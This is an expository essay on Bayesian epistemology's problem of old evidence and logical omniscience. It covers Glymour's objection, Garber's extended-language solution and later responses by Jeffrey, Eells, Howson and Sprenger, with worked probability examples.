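# Logical induction and the problem of old evidence

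## Bayesian reasoning and the problem of old evidence (1950 to 1980)

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief. It treats belief as a matter of degree, requires those degrees to obey the laws of probability, and gives a rule for changing them when new evidence arrives. The problem of old evidence is an objection to this theory, and the philosopher of science Clark Glymour gave it its standard form in 1980. Scientists often argue for a new theory from facts that everyone in the field has known for decades. Under the Bayesian rule, a fact that a reasoner is already certain of cannot raise her confidence in anything, so these arguments should have no force, but they plainly do.

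Logical induction, introduced in 2016, is a mathematical account of how a reasoner with limited time to think should assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It responds to a different complaint from the problem of old evidence, namely that a perfect Bayesian has nothing to learn about mathematics, because the laws of probability require her to be certain of every theorem from the start. The two subjects are connected by this requirement. When an old fact suddenly counts in favour of a new theory, the scientist has typically learned a logical truth, that the theory implies the fact.

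### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Certainty is 1 and flat disbelief is 0. One might doubt that people carry such numbers around, and the usual answer is that their bets reveal them. Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, sets out the method before criticising it. Fix a prize v, and find the largest stake u that a person will risk on a proposition A, where she wins v if A is true and loses u if A is false. At that largest stake the bet is worth exactly nothing to her on average, so

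v × P(A) − u × (1 − P(A)) = 0, and therefore P(A) = u / (u + v).

Someone who will risk up to three dollars to win one dollar on rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.75 in rain.

Credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms: no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The best-known argument that credences should be coherent goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It uses the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the reasoner but together guarantee her a loss. If she has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She will then have spent $1.20 on two tickets that together pay $1 whatever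 the weather. A Dutch book can be made against a reasoner exactly when her credences violate the axioms.

Glymour thinks the Dutch book argument proves less than its users want. Nobody will ever offer a bet on most of the propositions we have opinions about. People care about things other than the stakes, and a person can protect herself from a Dutch book by declining some of the bets, even at odds she thinks are good. He thinks coherent credences are only one way of avoiding a certain kind of absurdity.

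Coherence concerns credences at a single moment. For changes over time, Bayesians use a rule called conditionalization. Under this rule, when you learn E, your new credence in H is your old conditional credence P(H|E), which is your credence in H on the supposition that E is true. It equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). For example, suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads, and you draw a coin at random and toss it. Let H be the claim that you drew the two-headed coin, and E the claim that the toss comes up heads. Before the toss, your credence is 0.5 in H and 0.75 in E. Heads is certain if H is true, so your credence in "H and E" is also 0.5. When the coin lands heads, your credence in H rises to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

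The standard Bayesian definition of confirmation comes straight out of this rule. As Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, states it, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, for a given person, if and only if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Rewriting the conditional credence by Bayes' theorem shows what the definition rewards:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

In Bayesian reasoning, evidence supports a hypothesis when the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than it otherwise was. The more surprising the evidence was beforehand, the lower its probability P(E), and the more it supports a hypothesis that predicted it. This account of science is attractive and surely right in many ordinary cases, but its assumptions about logic cause problems.

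### A coin toss and a digit of pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer whose program is completely known to distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty. If the output depends on an input that somebody chose by tossing a coin out of the observer's sight, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look to find out how the coin fell. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, the definition of pi already fixes the answer, and she could find it by calculating. Until she does, her uncertainty is logical, meaning that it is about what follows from known facts or definitions.

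Coherence rules out logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then P(A) cannot exceed P(B), because the credence in B equals the credence in A plus the credence that B holds without A. Now let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it holds in every logically possible situation, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation forces her credence in B down to 0. In either case, she cannot assign B the credence of about one in ten that any sensible person would.

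Betting leads to the same conclusion. Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that the reasoner has credence 0.1 that it is. She will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. The ticket pays in every possible state of the world, so she is certain to lose 90 cents. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, defines incoherence as openness to a series of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. By that definition she is incoherent, because her credence about this one digit is enough to expose her to a Dutch book.

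The resulting idealisation, that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what she believes, is called logical omniscience. Some philosophers accept it as a standard that ideal reasoners would meet and the rest of us fall short of. Garber finds it absurd that Bayesians must call it irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million, when they think it unfortunate but perfectly rational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. It is hard to see why only the first kind of ignorance should be a defect of reason.

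The idealisation also rules out weighing evidence for unproved conjectures, which mathematicians do all the time. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues report that they felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture. If the axioms of mathematics settle the conjecture either way, a coherent reasoner's credence was already 0 or 1 before Zhang began, so his proof could not have changed it.

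### Good, Savage and Hacking

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty at least as far back as *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), in which the British statistician I. J. Good set out to give the weighing of evidence a numerical meaning. Good worked with the logarithm of the odds, which he named "plausibility". Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with seeing that nobody can satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem without logical omniscience, and with proposing a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. They also find in the book an early form of the demand that any method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims be computable, so that a machine could carry it out.

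L. J. Savage's complaint carried particular weight because his own axioms had done much to make personal probability respectable. In a 1967 paper on difficulties in the theory of personal probability, he considered someone who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, she has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The theory is meant to guide sensible action, yet it requires her to waste effort and cannot represent the judgment that the answer isn't worth working out. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace a standard for such cases to Savage's paper. Under this standard, a reasoner who knows nothing that bears on a particular mathematical claim should give it a credence equal to the rate at which similar claims turn out true. For "the nth digit of pi is a 7", with n large, that is about 10 percent.

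In the same year, Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, proposed a change to the Dutch book argument. The reasoner who sells her ticket on the digit for 10 cents is bound to lose, but she cannot see this, and a bookmaker can't set out to exploit her without first finding the digit. Hacking therefore proposed replacing logical possibility in the argument with possibility for a particular person, where a situation is possible for her unless she knows that it isn't. She then has to be certain only of the logical truths she knows. She may have a credence of 0.1 in the digit until she does the calculation, and the rule that P(A) cannot exceed P(B) applies to her once she has learned that A implies B.

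This does remove the absurdity, and a good deal of later work builds on it. It is also very permissive. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the rule until somebody has proved the implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, which was the interesting question. Consider a person who is almost certain, for no reason, that some far digit of pi is a 9. So long as her credences in the ten digits sum to 1, Hacking's weakened condition finds no fault with her, although Savage's standard does. Nor does the condition settle how much Zhang's theorem should have moved anybody. (The logical induction criterion weakens the Dutch book differently, by counting only betting strategies that an efficient algorithm could carry out.)

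According to Garber, most Bayesians regarded logical omniscience as an acceptable weakness of the framework, an idealisation that let them explain how people learn from experience and leave mathematics for later. Glymour's argument made that separation hard to maintain because his examples came from physics and astronomy rather than mathematics.

### Glymour's argument

Glymour thought confirmation theory should explain why scientists took particular pieces of evidence to bear on particular theories, as deductive logic explains why a proof is valid. He observed that scientists commonly argue for a theory from evidence that is older than the theory. Copernicus relied on astronomical observations made over thousands of years. Newton argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's second and third laws, which astronomers had established before the *Principia* came out. In 1915 Einstein argued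 for general relativity, his new theory of gravity, from an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

Suppose a scientist knows E and then learns of a new hypothesis H, which she considers a serious possibility.

1. She already knows E, so P(E) = 1.
2. The credence in "H and not E" cannot exceed the credence in "not E", which is 0. All of her credence in H therefore lies in cases where E is true, and P(E|H) = 1 as well.
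3. Put both values into Bayes' theorem: P(H|E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H).
4. E confirms H only if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). The two are equal, so E does not confirm H.

These steps don't depend on what H is, so the equality holds whether H explains E well or has nothing to do with it. On Good's logarithmic scale, old evidence changes the plausibility of every hypothesis by zero.

An obvious reply is that nobody is ever completely certain of an observation. Grant it, and very little changes. P(E|H) can be at most 1, so P(H|E) can be at most P(H) divided by P(E). For a hypothesis that starts at 0.1, the most that E can do is this:

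| Credence in E beforehand | Highest possible credence in H after conditionalizing on E |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.111 |
| 0.99 | about 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

A scientist who is already 99 percent sure of the evidence can gain about a tenth of a percentage point of confidence in a theory from it. The effect is also perverse, because the more carefully astronomers check an anomaly, the less it can raise their confidence in the theory that later explains it.

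Glymour rejects two other quick replies. The first is that a theory may not imply the exact measured value of a quantity. Glymour answers that it can still imply that the value lies within some interval, which is all scientists believe anyway. The second is that an ideal Bayesian would have considered every possible theory from the beginning and would never meet a new one. Glymour grants that this may be so, but Bayesian confirmation theory was supposed to explain actual science by assuming that good scientists are roughly ideal Bayesians. Scientists commonly count old evidence in favor of new theories, which doesn't fit that assumption.

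### Mercury, and the credence one would have had

An obvious response is to replace the present credence in E with an earlier one. Someone who tosses a coin three times, gets two heads and a tail, and wants to know whether the coin is fair uses the credence she had in that result before tossing, not her present credence of 1. This suggests using an earlier credence in the Mercury case too.

The history of the Mercury case makes this harder than it sounds. The planet's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, slowly moves forward. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that it did not account for all of it. Around 1890 Simon Newcomb repeated the calculation with new values for the planets' masses and found a substantially larger discrepancy. The figure that Einstein had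 to explain was about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Both Le Verrier and Newcomb had replaced an infinite series with its opening terms without proving that the series converged, so the whole anomaly might have been an artefact of their mathematics. In 1912 Eric Doolittle reached virtually the same result as Newcomb by a method that did not assume convergence. Their values differed by some two arcseconds, and in the early 1920s a further check found an error of about that size in Newcomb's arithmetic. Einstein had already calculated the effect from his new theory in November 1915 and found that it gave the missing amount. He wrote afterwards that the discovery had given him heart palpitations. Glymour conjectures that without this result the British would never have mounted their eclipse expedition of 1919, which tested whether the Sun bends starlight.

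Astronomers' confidence in the anomaly in Mercury's orbit built up over fifty years. There was no single moment, like a coin landing, when their credence went from a definite low value to a high one. In cases like this, confidence may rise, fall and rise again. Some of the doubt about Mercury was itself logical, because a better telescope cannot settle whether a series converges.

If history supplies no value for P(E), perhaps a reasoner can construct one. Glymour finds a method implicit in some Bayesian writing, which is to multiply the credence in each rival theory of the day by the probability that theory gives to E, and add the results. This ignores the possibility that all the rivals are false, which can make the resulting credences incoherent. Suppose that the rivals together have credence 0.8 and give E a probability of 0.25, while the new theory has credence 0.1 and implies E. The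 constructed P(E) is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Conditionalizing on E then gives the rivals a credence of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and the new theory 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which sum to 1.5 even though the theories exclude one another. Adding a term for the new theory to P(E) doesn't solve the problem unless the reasoner is certain that one of the listed theories is true.

Glymour does find a procedure that keeps credences coherent. You lower your present credence in E to what it would have been in the relevant period, using a rule due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that adjusts your other credences to match, and then conditionalize on E again. Glymour doesn't dwell on the fact that Jeffrey's rule leaves every credence conditional on E unchanged, so conditionalizing returns you to your present P(H|E). If you were already nearly certain of E, you finish almost exactly where you began. If you were fully certain, the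 rule needs credences conditional on E's being false, which the usual definition doesn't supply. The procedure may measure how much E supports H, but it cannot make anybody more confident in H.

It is unclear which historical period should supply a credence unaffected by the old evidence. Glymour imagines that someone had measured how much the Sun bends starlight around 1900, before general relativity. A later physicist who wants a credence unaffected by the measurement must imagine what she would have believed in the nineteenth century, when the prejudices of the time would have made some bending seem quite likely. Johann von Soldner had derived a value for it from Newtonian principles in 1801. It is also unclear whether she should go back further and, if so, where she should stop. Worse, if support depended on such facts, most scientists would not be entitled to judge their own evidence,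 because they haven't studied the history closely enough to know what they would have thought.

The response that Glymour takes most seriously drops the search for an earlier credence in E. Real scientists are not perfect logicians. A theory has consequences that its inventor hasn't noticed, and what raises confidence may be the discovery that the theory implies the old fact. Write "H ⊢ E" for "H implies E", and B for everything else that the scientist believes. The suggestion is that

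P(H | B and E and (H ⊢ E)) > P(H | B and E).

In this solution, E has credence 1 throughout, and the new information is H ⊢ E. Glymour says that in a sense he believes this solution is correct, but he gives the Bayesians little credit for it. He doubts that plain implication is the relation that matters. If some structural link between theory and evidence matters instead, he argues, then the interesting task is to describe that link, and the change in credence is at best a by-product. He doesn't claim to have refuted the Bayesians, and says that none of his arguments is decisive.

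### Two questions about old evidence

Glymour's examples mix a static question with a dynamic one. The static question is why E still counts as a reason for H. A physicist today is certain of Mercury's perihelion advance and already knows general relativity well. Hearing about Mercury again won't raise her confidence in the theory, but she would still rightly list it among the reasons to accept the theory. The dynamic question is why confidence in H rose when somebody discovered the link between H and E. Garber, who drew the distinction, called these the ahistorical and the historical problem.

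Eells points out that the static question arises just as much when scientists propose the theory first and find the evidence later. When the starlight measurements of 1919 came in, they raised credence in general relativity in the ordinary Bayesian way. Now that they are old, P(H|E) equals P(H) for them too, so the standard definition no longer counts them as confirming any hypothesis.

The most promising approach here seems to be to use counterfactual credences. One might hold that E supports H if learning E would have raised the reasoner's credence in H, had she not already known E. Garber was willing to assume that some version of this would work. Eells was more doubtful and gave good counterexamples. In some, nobody would have thought of the theory without the evidence. In others, knowing E once saved the scientist's life, so without that knowledge she would now be dead and have no credences.

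The counterfactual approach doesn't answer the dynamic question, whatever its merits for the static one. Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915, but the approach describes only how much it would have risen if he hadn't already known about Mercury's orbit. One could reply that Bayesians don't need to explain the actual rise. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, argues that an inductive logic should be a theory of what supports what at a given time, and that how people ought to change their minds is a separate question. But that defence isn't open to anyone who offers conditionalization as the rule for changing one's mind, and conditionalization is what Glymour was attacking.

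The change in November 1915 came from a calculation that Einstein finished, not from a new observation of Mercury. Garber illustrated why this matters with cases where Glymour's conclusion seems correct. Suppose that a scientist builds a hypothesis expressly to account for E and knows all along that it will. She learns nothing when she later notes that it does, and her confidence shouldn't move, because her initial credence already included whatever credit the fit deserves. The puzzle arises only where the fit comes as a discovery. A logically omniscient reasoner can never make such a discovery, because she sees everything that a hypothesis implies as soon as she considers it, so for her every hypothesis is like one built to fit the facts. The dynamic problem is thus a consequence of logical omniscience, and Garber concluded that Bayesians could not finish their theory of learning from experience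 without a theory of how people learn logical truths.

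## Bayesian answers to Glymour (1983 to the present)

Garber answered Glymour in the 1983 paper that traced the puzzle to logical omniscience. He took up the suggestion Glymour had half accepted, that the scientist learns the implication and not the fact, and tried to formalize it in probability theory. Most later Bayesian answers either vary his construction or react against it.

Garber compared two rules for changing credences when somebody finds a proof. Under one, which he found in several papers by Good, a reasoner who learns that H implies E sets P(E|H) to 1 and then adjusts her other credences until they are as close to coherent as she can make them. She works towards coherence, but her credences need not be coherent at every moment.

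Garber objected that this rule hardly restricts how she repairs her credences. Suppose her credence is 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E". To make P(E|H) equal 1, she has to make these numbers equal. She can lower P(H) to 0.3, raise her credence in "H and E" to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, so the discovery may lower her credence in H, leave it unchanged, or raise it. She would also learn about theorems by one rule and about the weather by another, which still treats ignorance of logic as a special kind of ignorance. The worst fault is that when E is old, P(E|H) is already 1, so she has nothing to repair and the discovery doesn't change her credences.

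Garber preferred to have the reasoner conditionalize on the implication H ⊢ E. Conditionalizing determines all her new credences and is the rule she already uses for observations. But it requires her prior credence in H ⊢ E to be strictly between 0 and 1, which coherence seemed to forbid.

### Garber's extended language

A coherent reasoner accepts no set of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. Garber responded to Glymour by reconsidering what counts as a possible state. Some Bayesians imagine a single learning machine for the whole of science, working in one ideal language. On their view, the states are the logically possible ones, so a coherent reasoner must be logically omniscient. Garber called this global Bayesianism and thought it implausible, partly because nobody has such a language. Working statisticians instead list the few hypotheses and pieces of evidence that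 matter to a particular problem and assign credences to those. Garber called this local Bayesianism and compared it to using a hand-held calculator.

Inside the calculator, a hypothesis is a single unanalysed symbol. The user knows what it means, and relies on its meaning when she chooses its initial credence, but the calculation ignores its inner structure. Garber treated implications in the same way:

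1. Start with a language L, made up of simple sentences and everything one can build from them with "and", "or", "not" and "if".
2. For every pair of sentences X and Y in L, add a new simple sentence "X ⊢ Y", which the user reads as "X implies Y". Call the larger language L*.
3. Count as a possible state of the world any way of assigning "true" or "false" to the simple sentences of L*.
4. Call credences coherent if no set of acceptable bets loses in all of these states.

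Some of these states are logically impossible, because they make "H ⊢ E" false when H in fact implies E. But a bet against the implication wins in those states, so nobody can make a Dutch book, in this sense, against a reasoner who is unsure of the implication. She must still be certain of the tautologies of L*, which are compounds such as "H or not-H" that are true whether their simple parts are true or false.

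So far the new symbol could mean anything. Garber tied it to implication with one condition:

P(X and Y and (X ⊢ Y)) = P(X and (X ⊢ Y)).

In other words, she gives no credence to the case in which X is true, X implies Y, and Y is false. This is the probabilistic form of modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Y" from "X" and "X implies Y". One welcome consequence is that if she learns that a hypothesis implies two contradictory things, her credence in it must fall to 0. Garber proved that the condition doesn't bring omniscience back, since at least one coherent assignment satisfies it and gives every sentence of the form "X ⊢ Y" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where X is a tautology and Y a contradiction.

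Garber's condition only weakly constrains the meaning of "X ⊢ Y". It would hold equally well if "X ⊢ Y" meant "X and Y", and it does not guarantee that X implies Z whenever X implies Y and Y implies Z. He could have added further conditions, but each would limit what the reasoner can be unsure about. One such condition would defeat the solution by requiring anyone who is certain that "H is false or E is true" to be certain that H implies E. When E is old, the reasoner is certain that "H is false or E is true" for every H, so she would have to believe that every hypothesis implies E. Garber needs her to distinguish the truth of a conditional from its validity, which people do easily. For example, anyone who knows that Paris is in France is certain that either tea contains no caffeine or Paris is in France, but does not conclude that tea containing caffeine implies that Paris is in France.

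Garber then proved the result that he wanted. Make E certain, and choose any credences strictly between 0 and 1 for H and for H ⊢ E. Leaving aside cases in which L's own truth tables settle how H and E are related, infinitely many coherent assignments have these values, respect modus ponens, and raise H when the reasoner learns H ⊢ E. In his example both credences are 0.4:

| | H implies E | H does not imply E | Total |
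|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| H is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

She is already certain of E, so E is true throughout the table. When she learns the implication, she discards the column in which it fails, and her credence in H becomes 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. She uses no rule except conditionalization.

This is enough to answer the claim that Bayesians cannot make sense of such cases. Garber did not claim that it describes any actual scientist. To show that it does, one would have to establish that the scientist was unsure of the implication, had credences of the right shape, and became more confident because of the discovery. Garber guessed that the historical details would fit, and when he presented the paper in Minnesota, Glymour himself suggested that the Einstein case fitted the account.

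Glymour also objected that the interesting question is which link between theory and evidence matters. Garber replied that a Bayesian can read "⊢" as any link she likes, including Glymour's own. In Glymour's theory of confirmation, evidence supports a hypothesis when one can use other hypotheses to compute a positive instance of it from the data. Garber showed that such links are easy to construct. Given an equation relating physical quantities and some figures from a sociological survey, one can always invent an auxiliary hypothesis that maps the figures onto a solution of the equation. Relative to that hypothesis, the survey supports the equation. Garber held that prior credences determine which links should change our confidence in a hypothesis, and by how much. This is a fair reply, though it makes a great deal depend on the priors.

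Eells sympathised with Garber's aim but thought he had let the reasoner be uncertain of the wrong logical facts. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology of L*, however long, but she may doubt something as plain as "everything that is F is F" if it enters the language as a single symbol. H and E may also have a complicated structure that is not visible in L*. L* will then contain another pair of sentences with exactly the same structure, built explicitly from its simple parts. She has to recognise the connection between those sentences at once, so it is hard to see why she would miss the same connection between H and E.

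Eells thought that a rational person must recognise easy logical facts but may miss hard ones, though he offered no measure of difficulty. His objection doesn't refute Garber's proof that uncertainty about implications is consistent, but it shows that Garber had no plausible account of which implications a reasonable person could be unsure of.

### Why the discovery should raise confidence

Garber showed that learning H ⊢ E can raise credence in H. In a footnote he showed that it does so exactly when the reasoner thinks the implication more likely if H is true than if H is false. In his example these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. He admitted that he could not specify in any illuminating way when one should expect this condition to hold. There is no reason to expect it, for example, if H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws.

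Richard Jeffrey tried to fill the gap in the same volume, and in 1992 John Earman, a philosopher of science, restated his argument. Let A be "H implies E" and B be "H implies not-E". Jeffrey assumed the following:

- E is old, so P(E) = 1.
- The reasoner is unsure of H, of A and of B.
- A and B exclude each other, so H is consistent.
- Her credences respect modus ponens.
- Learning that H implies something about the matter, without learning what, would not make her less confident in H. In symbols, P(H | A or B) is at least P(H).

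Suppose that P(H) = 0.2, P(A) = P(B) = 0.3, and P(H | A or B) = 0.2. Because A and B exclude each other, "A or B" has credence 0.6, and "H and (A or B)" has credence 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If H and B were both true, H would imply not-E, so E would be false. She is certain of E, so "H and B" has credence 0 and "H and A" has the whole 0.12. Therefore P(H | A) = 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, and discovering A doubles her confidence in H.

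| What she might learn | Credence beforehand | Part of it in which H is true | Credence in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| H implies E | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| H implies not-E | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| H implies neither | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

In general, P(H|A) equals P(H | A or B) multiplied by (P(A) + P(B))/P(A). The multiplier is greater than 1 because P(B) is greater than 0. H becomes more probable because it could have turned out to imply something false but did not. On this account, a calculation resembles an experiment that the theory could have failed, even though every relevant observation was made long before.

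Nearly all the criticism concerns the assumption that P(H | A or B) is at least P(H). Jeffrey defended it with the example of Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravity would bear on the tides before he knew what it implied about them, and counted this in the theory's favour. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, thinks that Jeffrey confused being worth pursuing with being likely to be true. Definite claims about an interesting subject make a theory worth pursuing, but if anything they make it less likely to be true, because a theory that makes more claims can be wrong in more ways.

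Jeffrey's assumption also implies that if A and B are equally likely, P(H|A) is at least twice P(H), which is impossible if P(H) is above one half. Eells considers a theory that already has credence 0.6 from independent evidence. The assumption can hold for this theory only if the reasoner thinks it at least one and a half times as likely to imply E as to imply not-E. To Eells, this suggests that somebody designed the theory to explain E, in which case the reasoner does not discover that it fits E.

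Confirmation doesn't need the assumption either. Eells imagines an investigator who suspects that Einstein's equations have precise consequences for Mercury but expects them to be wrong. If her credences are 0.2 in H, 0.1 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.06 in "H and A", then hearing only that the theory implies something about Mercury would lower her confidence in it from 0.2 to 0.06/0.5, or 0.12. Hearing that it implies the right value would raise her confidence to 0.06/0.1, or 0.6. This looks like a good case of confirmation, but Jeffrey's argument doesn't cover it.

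Earman considered two replacements for Jeffrey's assumption. The first is that the scientist is certain that H either implies E or implies not-E. Her credence in "A or B" is then 1, so learning it changes nothing and Jeffrey's assumption holds trivially. But scientists usually discover such connections gradually. Einstein's paper on Mercury gave an incomplete explanation, since he had no proof that his solution of the equations was the only one that fitted the circumstances. The second replacement is that H is more credible if it implies E than if it implies neither E nor not-E. Sprenger objects that this comes very close to assuming the conclusion.

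Eells reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He removed the disputed assumption, looked for the weakest condition that could replace it, and found that this condition was equivalent to P(H|A) > P(H). He wrote that this put him "back to square one", and he concluded that no general justification exists. Whether a particular implication should count in favour of a theory depends on what the theory and the evidence are about and on everything else the scientist believes.

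### Subtracting the old evidence

Even if an approach like Garber's answers the dynamic question, the static question remains, because a physicist today already knows both the fact about Mercury and that general relativity implies it.

Eells proposed a historical answer, in which E is evidence for H for a particular person if learning E once raised her credence in H. This works well for observations that came after the theory, such as the starlight measurements of 1919. But it has a peculiar effect, as Eells himself pointed out. Two people can start with the same credences and end up knowing the same facts, yet E is evidence for H for one and against H for the other, only because they learned the facts in a different order. Suppose a person's credence in H is 0.5, and would be 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. If she learns E first, her credence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so E is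 evidence for H. If she learns F first, learning E later lowers her credence from 0.9 to 0.8, so E is evidence against H.

The historical answer gives the wrong result for Mercury. Sprenger notes that on Garber's account, the implication raised confidence in general relativity. The implication, rather than the orbit itself, would therefore be evidence for the theory.

Brian Skyrms suggested to Eells a comparison that doesn't depend on order. It starts from some initial credences, not necessarily anyone's actual ones, and conditionalizes them first on all the evidence and then on all the evidence except E. E supports H if the credence in H is higher with E included. In the numerical example H has credence 0.8 with E and 0.9 without it, so E counts against H for both people. This is a version of the counterfactual answer to old evidence. Colin Howson, long a leading defender of subjective Bayesianism,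 had developed another in a series of papers from 1984 onwards. As Sprenger describes it, Howson held that the support E gives H is the amount by which the scientist would change her odds on H if she learned E now. To find it, she subtracts E from her background knowledge and uses the credences that remain.

Subtraction is simple with coins, because each hypothesis about the coin fixes the probability of the result, but it is harder in most of science. Charles Chihara objected in 1987 that a person's background knowledge includes the consequences of what she knows, so deleting one sentence achieves nothing. If she removes the figure for Mercury's advance but keeps the tables of observations from which astronomers calculated it, she can calculate it again. She therefore has to remove some of the tables as well, and logic alone does not determine which. Different choices leave different credences,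 so the method may not settle how strongly E supports H, even where everyone agrees that it does.

David Christensen tried to keep actual credences and change the measure of support. He proposed replacing P(H|E) − P(H) with P(H|E) − P(H|not-E). Suppose a scientist has credence 0.1 in a theory H that implies E, and is 99 percent certain of E. The usual measure gives E a support of about 0.001, and Christensen's gives about 0.101, because H is certainly false if E is false. But if she is completely certain of E, calculating P(H|not-E) requires dividing by zero, so the measure is undefined in exactly the case that Glymour described. The measure can also credit E with support that came from other evidence. Whenever H implies E, P(H|not-E) is 0, so the measured support is simply P(H|E). A theory with two other strong arguments behind it would then get more support from E than a new theory that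 implies E equally well.

### Sprenger's combination

Sprenger combined the two approaches. The scientist learns that H implies E, as in Garber's account, and the credences are counterfactual, as in Howson's. They belong to an imagined scientist who understands theories and how they bear on data but makes imperfect inferences and does not know the whole observational record. Sprenger says that journal referees routinely make similar judgments when they ask how probable a result would be if the theory were true and if it were false.

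With A again standing for "H implies E", he assumed that E is certain given H and A. He also assumed that if H is false, then whether H implies E makes no difference to the probability of E, which is above 0. He illustrates this with Steven, who has had to cancel a ski trip. If Steven now remarks that he would have bought a new winter jacket for the trip, his remark neither raises nor lowers our credence that he will buy one. Finally, Sprenger required E not to be too probable in the case where H is true but doesn't imply it:

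P(E | H and not-A) < [(1 − P(A|not-H)) / P(A|not-H)] × [P(A|H) / (1 − P(A|H))].

If A is equally likely whether or not H is true, the right-hand side is 1, and the only requirement is that E not be certain in that case. From these assumptions he proved that P(H | E and A) is greater than P(H | E).

Let P(H) be 0.2 and let A have probability 0.3 whether or not H is true. Let E be certain if H is true and implies it, have probability 0.2 if H is true and does not imply it, and have probability 0.1 if H is false. Then P(E|H) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and

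- P(H|E) = (0.2 × 0.44) / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.52;
- P(H | E and A) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71.

This example also suggests why the implication A should be more likely if H is true, which Garber could not explain in general. When H is true, E is much more likely to occur if H implies it, so the fact that E occurred raises the probability of A from 0.3 to 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68. When H is false, E is no evidence for A, whose probability stays at 0.3. Garber's result depends on this difference, which comes from the known fact E. This seems to be the most illuminating idea in the literature on Garber's proposal. Sprenger's approach also gives the right result for a theory built to fit E, because A is then already certain given E and learning it adds nothing.

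The proof is less of an independent argument than it may look, because the inequality about P(E | H and not-A) is equivalent to the conclusion, given the other assumptions. Anyone who doubts that the implication should raise the probability of H in a particular case can reject the inequality for the same reason. The result is still useful, because it is easier to judge how probable the evidence would be without the implication than to judge the conclusion directly.

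Using counterfactual credences is riskier. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects that in the dynamic problem a scientist gains an insight while holding her actual beliefs, which include the old evidence. Einstein, for example, already knew about Mercury's orbit when he did his calculation. Sprenger's result applies to him directly only if his actual credences matched those he would have reached by conditionalizing the counterfactual credences on E. In the example above, he would have had to give his new theory a credence of 0.52, not 0.2, before he knew whether it implied E, by scoring it on data older than the theory. Perhaps an ideal scientist would do that, but the usual Bayesian rules do not require it, because conditionalization applies only to hypotheses that the reasoner has already considered.

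### Explanation in place of implication

Theories often account for facts without strictly implying them. Sprenger proved a second theorem for such cases, in which E is only highly probable given H and the explanatory link. Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, set out to relax the usual assumptions further. Their idea is easiest to see if one asks both whether H adequately explains E and whether its best rival does. There are four possible answers, and a scientist might have the following preferences among them:

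- If H alone explains E, she is more confident in H than if only the rival explains it, and more confident than if neither does.
- If both explain E, she is more confident in H than if only the rival does, and at least as confident as if neither does.

If she gives each of the four answers some credence, then learning that H explains E must raise her credence in H, because H is at least as credible in every case she keeps as in every case she discards, and strictly more credible in some. She doesn't need Jeffrey's assumption about informative theories or to imagine that E is unknown. Most people would share these preferences, but they are about how credible H is under various suppositions, which is what a sceptic would want explained.

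Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, grants Garber's original solution for the sake of argument and attacks the replacement of implication with explanation. He finds the new solutions "either unsound or under-motivated". The replacement does at least remove a justification for the modus ponens condition. The meaning of implication justifies that condition, and therefore justifies giving credence 0 to the case in which H is true and implies something false. A true theory can explain a fact while leaving it some chance of not occurring, so the corresponding condition for explanation has to come from a particular account of explanation.

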